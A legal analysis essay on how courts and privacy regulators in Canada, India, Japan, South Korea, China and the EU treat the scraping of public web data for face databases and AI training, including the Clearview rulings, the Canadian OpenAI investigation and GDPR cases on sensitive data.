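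The government may limit expression if it can justify the limit. Feasby objected that the exception depended on the source of the information, regardless of what a company did with it. Search engines also copy personal information from public pages without asking, so they would need consent from the people on those pages, just as Clearview did. He took it as common knowledge that search engines are an important, perhaps the most important, way people find information online. He also thought some people deliberately make their pictures easy to find, and could use privacy settings if they didn't want that. A rule that imposed the same consent requirement on Google and Clearview was therefore too broad.

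Feasby struck out the words about magazines, books and newspapers, so that "publication" would mean something intentionally made public. According to Blakes' *Alberta court expands scope of the publicly available exception to consent requirement*, the exception now covers information that individuals publish online, including on social media, without using privacy settings.

Clearview still lost, because Alberta also has a reasonable-purpose rule. Feasby called the combination of the consent and purpose rules a "belt and suspenders approach", and he had loosened only the consent rule. He upheld the finding that a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate to build a face database from billions of scraped images, including those of children. The purpose rule did not trouble him as the consent rule had, because it applies to each organisation separately, so a finding against Clearview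 does not threaten Google's use of the same pictures to help people find web pages. He gave Clearview 50 days to report on its progress in deleting Albertans' images and ending their collection.

Under this reasoning, a company can hardly defend itself by saying it targeted no one. Neither Clearview nor a search engine selects people, but Feasby would treat them differently because of what each does with the pictures.

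The Alberta and British Columbia rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because Iyer did not decide whether British Columbia's exception breaches the Charter. Clearview had raised the Charter to support its interpretation of the exception, but a court uses the Charter that way only when a provision is ambiguous, and this one was not. A lawyers' commentary, Mondaq's *Alberta privacy law unconstitutional key implications*, says the Alberta ruling does not bind the federal commissioner but strongly supports a challenge to the similar federal exception.

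*Judicial Reviews* (2021), the case page of the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, lists an appeal for 9 October 2026. No decision has been reported.

### Scraping as speech

Anyone may read a public web page, take notes and write about what they learned without asking the people it mentions. The free-speech case for scraping is that a crawler does the same thing faster, and that a company cannot publish what facts show if it may not gather them. The US Supreme Court considerably strengthened this argument in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when it struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. The Court reasoned that creating and disseminating information is speech.

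The argument is strongest for a collector that did not choose whose data it took. Such a collector cannot ask for consent from people it has not identified, so a consent rule amounts to a ban. The ban would also cover web archives and collections of text for historians, which serve the public and may have no other practical way to operate. Feasby raised a version of this concern about search engines.

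The main answer to this objection is that a law can let people read public information and still regulate what they do with it. In *ACLU v. Clearview AI* (2021), an Illinois state judge accepted that making faceprints has some constitutional protection but held that the state could still require consent for it. Clearview remained free to look at public photographs. This answer works well for faceprints, but a general consent rule for text applies to the copying itself, so the objection to it is stronger.

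In *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, activists and community groups sued Clearview in California. The company argued that its data gathering was protected speech and relied on the state's anti-SLAPP statute, which is meant to stop people using lawsuits to silence their critics. Under the statute, a defendant can have a claim dismissed early if the claim arises from protected speech, or conduct that furthers it, on a public issue, unless the claimant shows a probability of winning. In 2025 a California appeal court rejected Clearview's argument, so the company could not use the statute to have the claims dismissed early. The court did not decide whether Clearview had broken the law, and failing to qualify under the statute does not rule out a constitutional defence later.

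A chatbot developer has a stronger argument that it is part of a process that conveys meaning, because its product writes text on almost any subject for the general public. But it would have to persuade a court to consider the crawl together with that text, and the California ruling shows that a court may consider the crawl separately.

### What Scassa expected for language models

Scassa, who teaches law at the University of Ottawa, wrote about the Alberta ruling while four Canadian privacy commissioners were still investigating OpenAI. She thought generative AI would have been a better comparison for Clearview than Google was. In her view, Feasby might well find that scraping for AI training falls within the wider exception and has a reasonable purpose. She called a consent requirement for such training "fundamentally impractical". Mondaq's *Alberta judgment opens the door to the legitimization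 of data scraping* went further and described the ruling as a sign that AI training on public information was becoming legitimate.

Scassa paid more attention to the exception's limits. Even after Feasby's change, it applies only if it is reasonable to assume that the person concerned provided the information. The internet is full of party photographs, gossip and accusations posted by other people. The blogger's brother could therefore fall outside the exception even though she is within it, and a crawler cannot easily tell them apart. Scassa would prefer a legitimate interests rule like Europe's, with duties to assess and reduce the effect on privacy. That would at least require a developer to consider the brother's position, which an exception for public information does not.

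### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026) examines the training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. The commissioners of Canada, Québec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on 6 May 2026. OpenAI did not let the investigators examine its systems, so they relied largely on its written submissions and interviews with its staff.

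OpenAI told the commissioners that personal information in its training data was incidental to its broader goal of obtaining a large and varied body of text. It said that removing all of this information would be neither feasible nor desirable, since its models need some to learn from. The commissioners rejected the word "incidental". They accepted that OpenAI did not exclusively target personal information, but found that it had collected significant amounts of it to train its models. The Québec commission added that whether the collection was incidental did not affect the company's duties under Québec law.

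All four commissioners accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose, so OpenAI did better than Clearview on that point. But they objected to the scale and nature of the collection. OpenAI had removed some material, such as duplicates and pornography, and for GPT-4 it had dropped sites that compile personal details about people. It had not screened out social media, discussion forums or websites aimed at children. The commissioners concluded that the collection was overbroad and that its benefits did not outweigh the risks to privacy.

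Part of the commissioners' reasoning is weak. OpenAI disputed that any less intrusive method would have worked as well. The commissioners pointed to a filter it had since developed to mask personal identifiers before training, and took this as proof that "with innovation and forethought" a less intrusive method would have been available for the older models at comparable cost. A tool that exists in 2025 is poor evidence of what a developer could have built several years earlier. OpenAI's failure to exclude children's websites is a better criticism, because it was already excluding other categories of site.

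OpenAI did not generally claim the consent exception for publicly available information, though it suggested that the exception might cover some material licensed from news publishers. The commissioners said a general claim would have failed. More than 99% of the pre-training data was crawled from many kinds of public sources, and people had posted the information for unrelated purposes. The commissioners acknowledged that the Clearview appeals could change how much information qualifies, but did not expect them to change the overall result.

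OpenAI relied on implied consent, which an organisation infers from the circumstances. It cited Feasby's remark that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index them. The commissioners replied that people had become familiar with search engines over many years, whereas ChatGPT was new and produced text of its own, some of it false. Nobody posting a product review a decade earlier could have expected it to be used to train a chatbot. Some of the information was also sensitive, and sensitive information normally requires express consent. OpenAI suggested that news coverage might have led people to its website to learn about its practices. The commissioners called this speculative and noted that OpenAI would already have had these people's data.

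The commissioners disagreed about what should happen next. The federal commissioner decided that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models if it significantly reduces the risk to privacy. People now know more about AI, the older models have been retired, and OpenAI says it has used the new filter throughout the training of its current models. In OpenAI's own tests, the filter found 98 to 99% of the personal information in a set of artificial texts, after some tuning on examples from the benchmark.

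This stretches the meaning of "consent". The federal commissioner acknowledged that future datasets will probably still include private individuals' information, some of it posted by others without their knowledge, but thought this might be a small subset. The blogger's brother cannot have agreed, even by implication, to the use of a post he has never heard of. The federal commissioner called the result consent but in substance weighed the developer's needs against the remaining risk, as a European regulator does when assessing legitimate interests.

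British Columbia and Alberta have more specific statutes. In British Columbia, an organisation can infer consent from someone's conduct only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the individual voluntarily provides the information to the organisation for that purpose. Alberta's rule is similar. Both laws also allow an organisation to obtain consent by notifying the individual and giving them a reasonable chance to refuse. The people whose information was in the crawl did not give it to OpenAI and received no notice. Neither masking names nor greater public familiarity with AI meets either requirement.

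The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports the two provinces' conclusion that OpenAI's models use scraped data for which it "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent". In the full report, however, both provinces declined to rule on newer models. Still, if OpenAI keeps crawling the web in the same way, it is hard to see how it could meet their requirements.

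OpenAI also relied on an exception in Québec's law for journalistic, historical or genealogical material that legitimately informs the public. The Québec commission accepted that this might cover some data from recognised news publishers, but refused to extend it to training in general because not everything on the web is journalism. It also did not regard a chatbot's answers as journalism, since they come from statistical predictions without editorial judgement or a reliable commitment to accuracy. The commission found that OpenAI had not sufficiently documented how people were informed or, where necessary, gave consent, and it left the consent issue unresolved.

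OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised several changes, including a Canadian blog post about its privacy practices, plainer information about its sources and quarterly reports to the commissioners until it has met its commitments. The regulators in British Columbia, Alberta and Québec can all issue binding orders, as they did against Clearview, but they announced none against OpenAI in May. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators joined the recommendations and agreed to monitor the company's actions, so ChatGPT remained available in both provinces even though they had found that OpenAI trained its earlier models on personal information without valid consent.

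## Asian courts and regulators

OpenAI told the Ontario court that it had done its crawling and training elsewhere. It made the same argument in India, where a judge examined it in more detail. The news agency ANI sued in Delhi in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles to train ChatGPT and that the chatbot reproduced them in its answers. In July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court ruled on ANI's request for an interim injunction, a temporary ban pending trial, in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI Opco LLC* (2026). The case is about copyright, so it does not settle what a company owes the people named in the articles, but it does address a company that collects data abroad.

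### Training on servers outside India

Bansal first considered whether his court had the power to hear the case. India's Copyright Act lets owners sue where they do business, and ANI's head office is in Delhi. OpenAI also accepted that it offers ChatGPT to users across India. A collector that aimed at nobody in India therefore has less protection there than in the United States, where, under *Walden*, a claimant's home is not enough to bring a foreign defendant to court. But the Indian rule helps only copyright owners, and India's 2023 data protection act sends complaints about personal data to a regulator.

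OpenAI argued that even if an Indian court could judge the chatbot's answers, it could not judge the training, which had taken place entirely on foreign servers, because the Copyright Act does not apply outside India. The two court-appointed independent advisers disagreed with each other about this. Adarsh Ramanujan, a lawyer, said that training involves accessing data in India and transmitting it abroad. Professor Arul George Scaria agreed with OpenAI on this point and noted that Getty had dropped its training claim in London.

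Bansal provisionally agreed with Ramanujan. He called storage on American servers "a terminal step in the chain of events" that began with access from India, and he saw no reason to examine only the last step. Otherwise, he reasoned, infringers could evade Indian law by moving that step abroad. He also declined to consider training and answers separately, because the answers depend on the training and reach users in India.

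The precedents he cited give this only modest support. In *Neetu Singh v. Telegram* the court refused to let Telegram rely on having its servers in Singapore, but people were circulating the copied course materials within India. In *Blueberry Books v. Google India* the judges declined to accept Amazon's account of where the infringement had happened because the other side disputed it, whereas nobody disputes that OpenAI trains its models abroad.

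There also seems to be little evidence so far linking ChatGPT's answers to its training. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) explains that the training data for the models in question ended before ANI published the articles it relied on. ChatGPT had more likely found them through live search, and Bansal saw insufficient evidence that it had memorised ANI's work.

His main argument resembles the Australian tribunal's reasoning about Clearview, and it has the same weakness when an Indian resident's post is on a foreign server.

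Both sides have challenged the ruling. ANI appealed against the refusal of an injunction, as Business Standard reported in *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). In a filing of 21 November, OpenAI disputes the finding on overseas training, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). The company argues that merely accessing content does not breach copyright, so nothing it did in India was unlawful. This seems a better argument than the location of its servers, because it addresses the first step in Bansal's reasoning. ANI replies that training starts with taking content from its website in India. The court was due to hear the appeal on 5 December, and no ruling has been reported.

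OpenAI had won the July ruling on other grounds. Bansal thought that training could fall within a copyright exception for private or personal use, including research, even when a commercial company does it. It helped OpenAI that anyone could read ANI's articles for free and that ANI had not blocked the company's crawlers. That reasoning is hard to apply to data subjects, who, unlike ANI, often don't control the website where their data appears. ANI also knew what its archive might be worth, having offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million.

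### Data that Indians publish themselves

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Government of India, 2023) applies to data processing abroad only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. Parliament left out an earlier draft's clause on profiling. Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm, concludes that a foreign organisation could apparently profile people in India for research without coming under the Act.

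The "we targeted no one" defence may therefore work better in India than in Europe. On this reading, the Act would probably not apply to a foreign face-search company without Indian customers, however many Indian faces it held. Under the GDPR, such a company could still count as monitoring people's behaviour.

A company with Indian users may benefit from a different provision. Section 3(c)(ii) excludes from the Act any personal data that the person concerned has made publicly available, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. The Act's example is a woman who reveals personal data on social media while blogging her views. If the Lyon blogger lived in India, a developer could use her details from the boat post without her consent. She would also lose the Act's other protections for those details, including the right to have them erased.

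This exclusion applies whatever the collector's aim. It covers a company that picks out one woman and gathers everything she has ever posted, as well as a company whose crawler happens upon one page. LiveLaw's *Consent That Was Never Asked* criticises the law for this, because scattered posts can together reveal someone's health, politics or movements even if each post is harmless.

Her brother did not publish anything, so his details remain protected. The Act has no general equivalent of Europe's legitimate interests basis, so a commercial developer would normally need his consent. The Internet and Mobile Association of India told the government that AI companies can't practically check whether people posted their data themselves, as Inc42 reported in *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*. Two of its members, Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment, disagreed.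 The association is probably right about the difficulty, but the brother would have no protection without the condition that people must have posted the data themselves.

India's government has described the 2023 data protection Act as stricter than its wording suggests. In August 2024 a minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of Parliament that the rules on scraping public user data require consent. IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* points out that this contradicts section 3(c)(ii). In February 2025 the ministry referred instead to the Information Technology Act, which penalises unauthorised extraction of data, according to Mondaq's *India's first GenAI litigation and the case for a statutory licensing model*. A court would presumably follow the wording of the 2023 Act over a minister's summary of it. The detailed rules issued in 2025 neither define "made publicly available" nor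 mention scraping, according to a commentary in the Law School Policy Review (2026).

A developer that can't rely on section 3(c)(ii) might try the Act's exemption for research, archiving and statistics. The exemption requires safeguards and forbids using the data to make decisions about specific individuals. A developer with no interest in particular people could meet the second condition more easily than a company selling background checks, but it would still have to show that commercial training is research. AZB & Partners think Bansal's broad view of "research" might influence how courts read the exemption, but it might not, because copyright law protects expression and privacy law protects people. The Law School Policy Review commentary finds nothing in the rules to suggest that large-scale training qualifies by default.

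Most of this is still untested. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in India* describes a phased start, in which the provisions establishing the new regulator took effect in November 2025. Under the timetable announced then, the main duties begin in May 2027.

### Japan's warning to OpenAI

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets a company collect ordinary personal information without consent, whether or not it is public, provided the company specifies its purpose and doesn't use improper means. Collecting sensitive information, which includes medical history, criminal records and race, normally requires consent. One exception is sensitive information that the person concerned, a public body, a news organisation or certain other parties have already made public.

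In June 2023 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information from ChatGPT's users or anyone else without consent. When gathering training data, OpenAI was to take steps to keep sensitive information out, and to reduce any that got in as soon as possible after collection. If it still found some, it had to delete it or make the person unidentifiable before turning the text into a training dataset. It also had to stop collecting such information from a particular site if the person concerned or the commission asked, unless it had a good reason to refuse.

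The commission had not established that OpenAI had broken the law, and it did not suggest that the company was looking for anyone's medical records. In its instructions, it assumed that a crawler would pick up some anyway. A developer could not answer this warning by saying it had targeted no one, because the commission was asking what it did to avoid collecting sensitive information and what it did when it found some.

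Those duties are hard to meet at the scale of a web crawl, since even the several models that Minamoto and colleagues combined probably missed some sensitive texts. The commission's qualifications, such as "as far as possible", allow for imperfect filtering, but a developer that doesn't filter at all could hardly rely on them.

### Japan's 2026 exemption for AI development

The Japanese parliament has since relaxed the consent rules. It passed the amendments on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated them a week later as Act No. 56, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*. The changes should take effect within two years of promulgation. Until then, the old rules on sensitive information apply.

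Japan's new exemption lets businesses collect and share personal data without consent solely for statistical analysis and AI development. Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that the exemption covers sensitive information such as criminal records, race and medical history. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), written before the bill passed, describes a narrower exemption. It covers personal data, or sensitive information that is already public, when a company uses it only to create statistical information, which would include some AI development.

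The bill also attached conditions, so calling a product AI would not be enough to avoid asking for consent. A company would have to disclose publicly what statistical data was involved, and any third party receiving the data would have to agree in writing to use it for statistical purposes, according to the International Bar Association's *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*. IAPP's *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* calls the bill a targeted change to particular consent rules, as opposed to a general test like Europe's.

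Legal 500's *Japan* explains that developers had been unsure whether they could collect public web pages for training when some contained sensitive information. The exemption should remove much of that doubt for a general language model, because training is a statistical process. It is less clear how the exemption applies if the finished model can repeat a named person's diagnosis, because that output is about an individual. A face-search engine like Clearview's would fit the exemption poorly, because its purpose is to return information about one person.

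Under this exemption, a collector's lack of interest in individuals therefore helps it, provided that it later uses the data in a way that is consistent with that lack of interest. Regulations and guidelines still have to settle the details. Several opposition parties, including the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito, rejected the bill because they were still concerned about possible harm to the public.

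The same amendments introduced administrative fines. PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) notes that the Act covers foreign companies only when they handle information about people in Japan in connection with providing goods or services there. A foreign company that publishes training data but does no business in Japan is probably outside the consent rules and the fines, while OpenAI, which has many users in Japan, is not.

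### South Korea's rules for public data

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, makes it harder for companies to defend themselves by saying they have no local business. Its 2024 guidance covers foreign companies that offer services to people in South Korea, have a place of business there, or handle Koreans' data in a way that directly and substantially affects those people. A face-search company would probably meet the third condition, but a language-model developer with no Korean users might not, because the effect of including one old post in a vast training set is hard to show.

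In guidance published in July 2024, the commission said that developers may rely on legitimate interests, rather than consent, to collect public personal information for AI, as they can in Europe. Under the Korean statute, the company's interest must clearly outweigh the rights of the person concerned. The commission expects safeguards such as checking where data came from and removing identifiers, but lets developers choose a combination that suits their system.

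South Korea's Supreme Court had already accepted some reuse of public data without fresh consent. In 2016 it ruled on a legal information company that had taken a law professor's details from public sources, including his university's website, and supplied them to paying customers. The court held that a company does not need separate consent if its use falls within what the person can objectively be taken to have agreed to by making the data public. It is easier to infer that a professor agreed to the reuse of his job title than that someone who wrote a forum post long before ChatGPT agreed to its use in AI training.

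In March 2024 the commission also reported on an inspection of six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Korean company Naver. It found that training data collected from the open web could include Koreans' resident registration numbers and credit card numbers, and that some developers were not doing enough to remove them beforehand. It planned to give the companies a list of web pages where it had found exposed identifiers. A developer with that list would find it harder to say that it could not have known what it was collecting, at least from those pages.

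The commission's best-known actions against foreign AI companies mainly concern their handling of users' data rather than scraping. In July 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, then under $3,000, for not promptly reporting a leak that affected 687 Korean users. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot in South Korea on the commission's recommendation. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. Both OpenAI and DeepSeek had Korean users, so neither could deny a connection with the country.

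In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (roughly $93,000) in a case about Iruda, a chatbot the company had launched in December 2020. Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on some 9.4 billion private KakaoTalk messages, collected from about 600,000 people who used its apps to analyse their relationships. The commission held that a line in the privacy policy about developing new services did not tell users that their conversations would be used for a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also failed to remove names, phone numbers and addresses before training.

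Scatter Lab was not interested in any particular couple, just as a company that crawls the web is not interested in any particular blogger, and the commission did not treat that as an excuse. But Scatter Lab's users had given it their messages for a specific purpose, so their complaint is much stronger than that of someone who posted on a public page. The case therefore applies more readily to a company that trains on its own users' chats than to one that crawls the public web.

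### Disclosed information in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers foreign companies in much the same way as the GDPR. It applies if a company handles data abroad to provide products or services to people in China, or to analyse or assess their behaviour. Collecting their posts in a general crawl does not clearly serve either purpose.

Article 27 lets a company handle personal information "within a reasonable scope" without consent if the person disclosed it or someone else disclosed it lawfully, unless the person refuses. The company needs consent if its use would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests. The law does not define a reasonable scope, but the test depends on what a company does with the information, as Alberta's purpose rule does. A face search engine could therefore fail the test even if every photograph was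 public.

Chinese courts disagreed about the reuse of public information before this law took effect. In two similar cases, commercial websites had republished official court judgments that named the claimants. In 2019 a Suzhou court held that a data company should have removed the material when the claimant asked. In 2021 a Beijing court held that another company's republication was lawful, giving more weight to the value of open judgments. Article 27 is closer to the Suzhou approach because it includes a right to refuse. Neither case involved training a model. Both websites also made it easier to find information about a named person, which a training set normally does not do.

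China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information in training data. Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law can supply that basis. A later regulation, in force since January 2025, deals more directly with accidental collection. A company whose automated tools unavoidably collect unnecessary personal information, or information for which it lacks the required consent, must delete or anonymise it. If that is technically difficult, the company must stop using the information except to store and protect it.

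Under this rule, a company can't use the "we targeted no one" defence to justify training on information, as collectors usually do, even if it couldn't avoid collecting that information.

### One forum post under four laws

Suppose a woman writes on an open forum, under her own name, that she is recovering from cancer and that her sister, whom she also names, has diabetes. A developer in California copies the thread in a general crawl, from a server outside Asia, and trains a language model on it. The answers below depend on where the two sisters live. The last two columns assume that the developer offers a chatbot in that country and that training the model is sufficiently connected with that offer.

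| Country | If the developer has no users there | Her own illness | Her sister's illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | The 2023 Act does not apply | The Act does not protect it, because she published it | The developer needs consent, unless training counts as research |
| Japan | The privacy act does not apply | The developer needs no consent, because she published it | The developer needs consent now, but may not once the 2026 exemption takes effect |
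| South Korea | The privacy act may apply if the effect on her is direct and substantial | The developer probably needs separate consent for health data | The developer probably needs separate consent for health data |
| China | The privacy law applies only if the developer analyses or assesses behaviour | The "reasonable scope" rule may help, but health data normally needs separate consent | The rule helps less, because the disclosure may not have been lawful |

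In India and Japan, a developer's best defence is that it does no business there. Once it has users there, who wrote a post matters more than whether the developer was looking for the writer. If a woman posts about her own health and her sister's, a crawler can't reliably tell which details are the poster's own, so the developer would have to filter out the health details or find an exemption that covers both sisters.

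The result might change if the developer had deliberately crawled cancer forums. In India the Act would still not cover the woman's own details. In South Korea and China the developer would find it harder to argue that its interest clearly outweighed hers, or that its use was reasonable. Japan's new exemption might still cover the developer if it used the posts only to produce statistical results, such as a model of how patients describe their symptoms, but not if it compiled a list of patients from them.

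## Sensitive data collected by accident

If the two sisters in the forum thread lived in Lyon, information about their illnesses would be special category data under the GDPR. This category includes data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sex life and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits using such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. A developer may therefore have a valid legal ground for using most of a page but still break the law by using one sentence of it.

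Only two of the exceptions look relevant to a general crawl. One is explicit consent, which a developer can't get from people it hasn't identified. The other covers data that a person has "manifestly made public" herself, such as a politician's party membership. It probably covers what the woman wrote about her own cancer, but not what she wrote about her sister's diabetes, because the sister published nothing. Most of the other exceptions concern matters such as medical care, employment law and legal claims. The research exception needs a basis in EU or national law.

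Sensitive data is a broad legal category. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU, whose rulings on the GDPR bind national courts, held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner can fall under Article 9, because it may reveal the person's sexual orientation. No filter will find every such sentence. If English pages resembled the Japanese ones that Minamoto and colleagues searched, the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's cleaning would include about 4.5 million obvious cases, where a document ties an identifiable person to a sensitive fact. This estimate is rough because Japan's list of sensitive categories differs from Europe's.

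Collectors reply that they were not looking for sensitive data, and so should have to act only when someone objects. The Court of Justice rejected the first half of that argument in 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, holding that the ban applies whether or not the company aims to obtain sensitive information. It also held that when a company collects mixed data in bulk and cannot separate it at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. The EDPB repeated this in its 2024 opinion on AI models.

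Taken literally, that would make almost every web crawl in Europe unlawful. Yet the EDPB, CNIL and the ICO all accept that a developer can sometimes scrape the web on the basis of legitimate interests, which would mean little if Article 9 prohibited almost every crawl. The literal reading and the regulators' position can't both be right. The second half of the collectors' argument, about waiting for an objection, has better support, from a ruling about search engines.

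### Four complaints against Google

*GC v Google* (2019), a Court of Justice of the EU case usually cited as *GC and Others v. CNIL*, began when four people in France asked Google to stop showing certain links in searches for their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage about a local politician's alleged affair with a mayor. Another led to an article naming a man as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology, a post he had since left. The other two people objected, one to a report of a criminal investigation that ended without a trial, the other to a report of a conviction for sexual assaults on minors. Google refused, and CNIL declined to intervene. France's highest administrative court then asked the Court of Justice whether the ban on using sensitive data applied to search engines.

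The judges said that the law's restrictions on sensitive data applied to Google, even though it had copied and indexed these pages along with everything else. The law contained no general exemption for search engines, and creating one would have defeated the purpose of giving sensitive data extra protection.

The judges then limited what the ban required. Under the ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-136/17/ Judgment*, it applies to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google had not written the pages but was responsible for listing them when someone searched for a person's name, so the judges held that the ban could take effect only through a check of that listing, made at the person's request. According to *(1) GC (2) AF (3) BH (4) ED v CNIL*, a case summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, a search engine's full duties begin with that request.

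Once somebody asks, Google must remove a link to sensitive data unless an exception applies or the link is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information. A link to information about a private person's illness would rarely meet that test.

The ruling is weakest on the period before anyone asks for a link to be removed. The judges thought it scarcely conceivable that a search engine would seek people's consent before indexing pages about them. But they did not name another exception that would cover the indexing, and European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) complains that nobody has ever established which one Google relies on. The ruling has a clear practical reason, since the alternative was to outlaw search engines, but its basis in the text of the statute is harder to find.

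The ban applied to Google even though it had no interest in anyone's religion or love life. The judges reduced its duties because of what a search engine does and what it can realistically check. A developer that wants the same treatment has to show that it is in a similar position, which it can't do just by saying that it targeted no one.

### Meta's training in Cologne

The first important attempt to extend this reasoning to AI came from Germany. Meta had announced that it would train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. North Rhine-Westphalia's consumer protection organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the organisation argued, among other things, that Meta had not shown a legitimate interest. The court refused the request on 23 May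 2025, a few days before training was due to start.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, that it needed very large amounts of data and that its safeguards were useful. Meta had told users about the plan and offered them a way to object. Article 9 of the GDPR was the harder part of the case because public posts contain a lot of information about health, religion and politics.

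For what users post about themselves, the judges relied on the exception for data that people have made public. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, they thought it covered anything in a public account or post, because an average user must know that anyone can see it and that search engines can find it. That reasoning fits somebody who chose the public setting last year, but it is less convincing for old posts, because many users never touched their settings. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice had asked whether the user deliberately chose, with full knowledge, to open the data to an unlimited number of people.

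The exception doesn't cover a post in which a user mentions a friend's depression. For such posts, the Cologne judges drew on the search engine ruling. According to heise online, they assumed that the ban needs "activation" by the person mentioned, who must ask Meta to remove the data from the post or from the training set. Until the friend asks, Meta may train on the post. The judges indicated that they were not entirely sure this was right.

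On that reasoning, the outcome depends on whether the friend has made a request, not on what Meta was looking for. The ruling therefore supports the "we targeted no one" defence less than its result suggests. Meta's lack of aim still matters indirectly, because a company that set out to collect posts about depression could hardly say that it was unable to check for them.

The comparison with Google also fails because the friend is less able to protect herself. The four French complainants could search Google for their own names. The friend can't see Meta's training set and may not know that the post exists. Even if she finds out and asks Meta to delete the post from the dataset, that would protect her only against later models, whereas Google can remove a link from its results.

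Law firms have read the decision differently. Freshfields (2025) found the dismissal convincing and in line with the views of the Irish regulator and the EDPB. Taylor Wessing (2025) warned that it is no "free pass" and that companies must still check each case. It also noted the court's suggestion that a company may need to explain less when it uses data to improve the service users signed up for, since users are more likely to expect that use. Mondaq expected criticism of the result on sensitive data and on data about minors.

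The Hamburg data protection commissioner had told the Cologne court of serious concerns about Meta's plans and announced an urgent procedure to stop the training in Germany, but dropped the procedure after the judgment. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a Dutch foundation's similar request because it was not urgent, so the court did not decide the question of sensitive data. The Cologne decision was a preliminary assessment in fast-track proceedings. It can't be appealed, but it doesn't bind other courts.

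The Cologne decision also applies poorly to a general crawl. Meta trained on posts from its own services, so it knew whose account each post came from and whether the account was public, and it could notify the account holders. A company that copies the forum thread has only the text, so it can't give either sister a chance to object before training starts. A developer that relied on the decision for crawled pages would be asking a court to extend reasoning that the original judges already had doubts about.

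### A false advertisement in Romania

Six months later the Court of Justice decided a case in which waiting for a complaint was not enough. Somebody had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site run by Russmedia Digital that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it, and it remained available there, according to Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

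Russmedia could claim as plausibly as any crawler's operator that it had targeted no one. It had not written the advertisement, chosen the woman or wanted information about her sex life. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had thought that a marketplace did not have to check its users' advertisements in advance.

The judges disagreed and held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement, because the public could see it only thanks to the marketplace. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publication and verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. Russmedia could not avoid these duties by relying on the rules that protect hosting companies from liability for their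 users' content. Reed Smith describes the ruling as a potential shift from reacting to complaints towards preventing harm before publication.

### Search engine or marketplace

A model developer, like Google, copies pages that strangers wrote for other readers. It has no contract with the authors and no way to ask them for identification. If a page from 2014 describes its author's sister, the developer cannot ask the author to prove that her sister consented. Russmedia, by contrast, received each advertisement from somebody who was using its site at that moment, so it could hold the advertisement back until that person answered a question.

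But the developer, like Russmedia, also has a natural point at which to check the data. Months may pass between the crawl and the training run, and the software that already filters every document could also flag information about health or religion, at some cost. Google, by contrast, has to keep its index close to the live web, so a long review before listing pages would damage the service.

The two companies also served different public interests. The Court was lenient with Google partly because people need search engines to find information that others have published. A chatbot can serve that interest too, but it rarely needs training data about a private person's diabetes to do so. Delisting a page from Google makes it harder to find, but deleting the sentence from a training set takes nothing away from readers, who can still find the thread.

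The main argument against applying *Russmedia* is that training is not publication. The Romanian woman was harmed because anyone could read and copy the advertisement. Most sensitive sentences in a training set are never repeated to anybody, and a duty to check for them in advance seems excessive if the model never outputs them. This argument depends on the model not reproducing what it has learned, which is a factual matter that varies between models. The argument also does not help a company that releases the dataset itself. CommonPool's makers published a list of links, which looks rather like a search index, but anyone who downloads the images also receives the disability information on the CV.

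A sensible court would probably draw on both rulings. The developer can't verify who wrote each page, so it can't meet the second half of the *Russmedia* duty. But it can look for sensitive data and remove what it finds before training, and a company with the time and software to do that has a weaker excuse than Google had for not checking in advance. No court has yet decided this for a language model trained on a general crawl.

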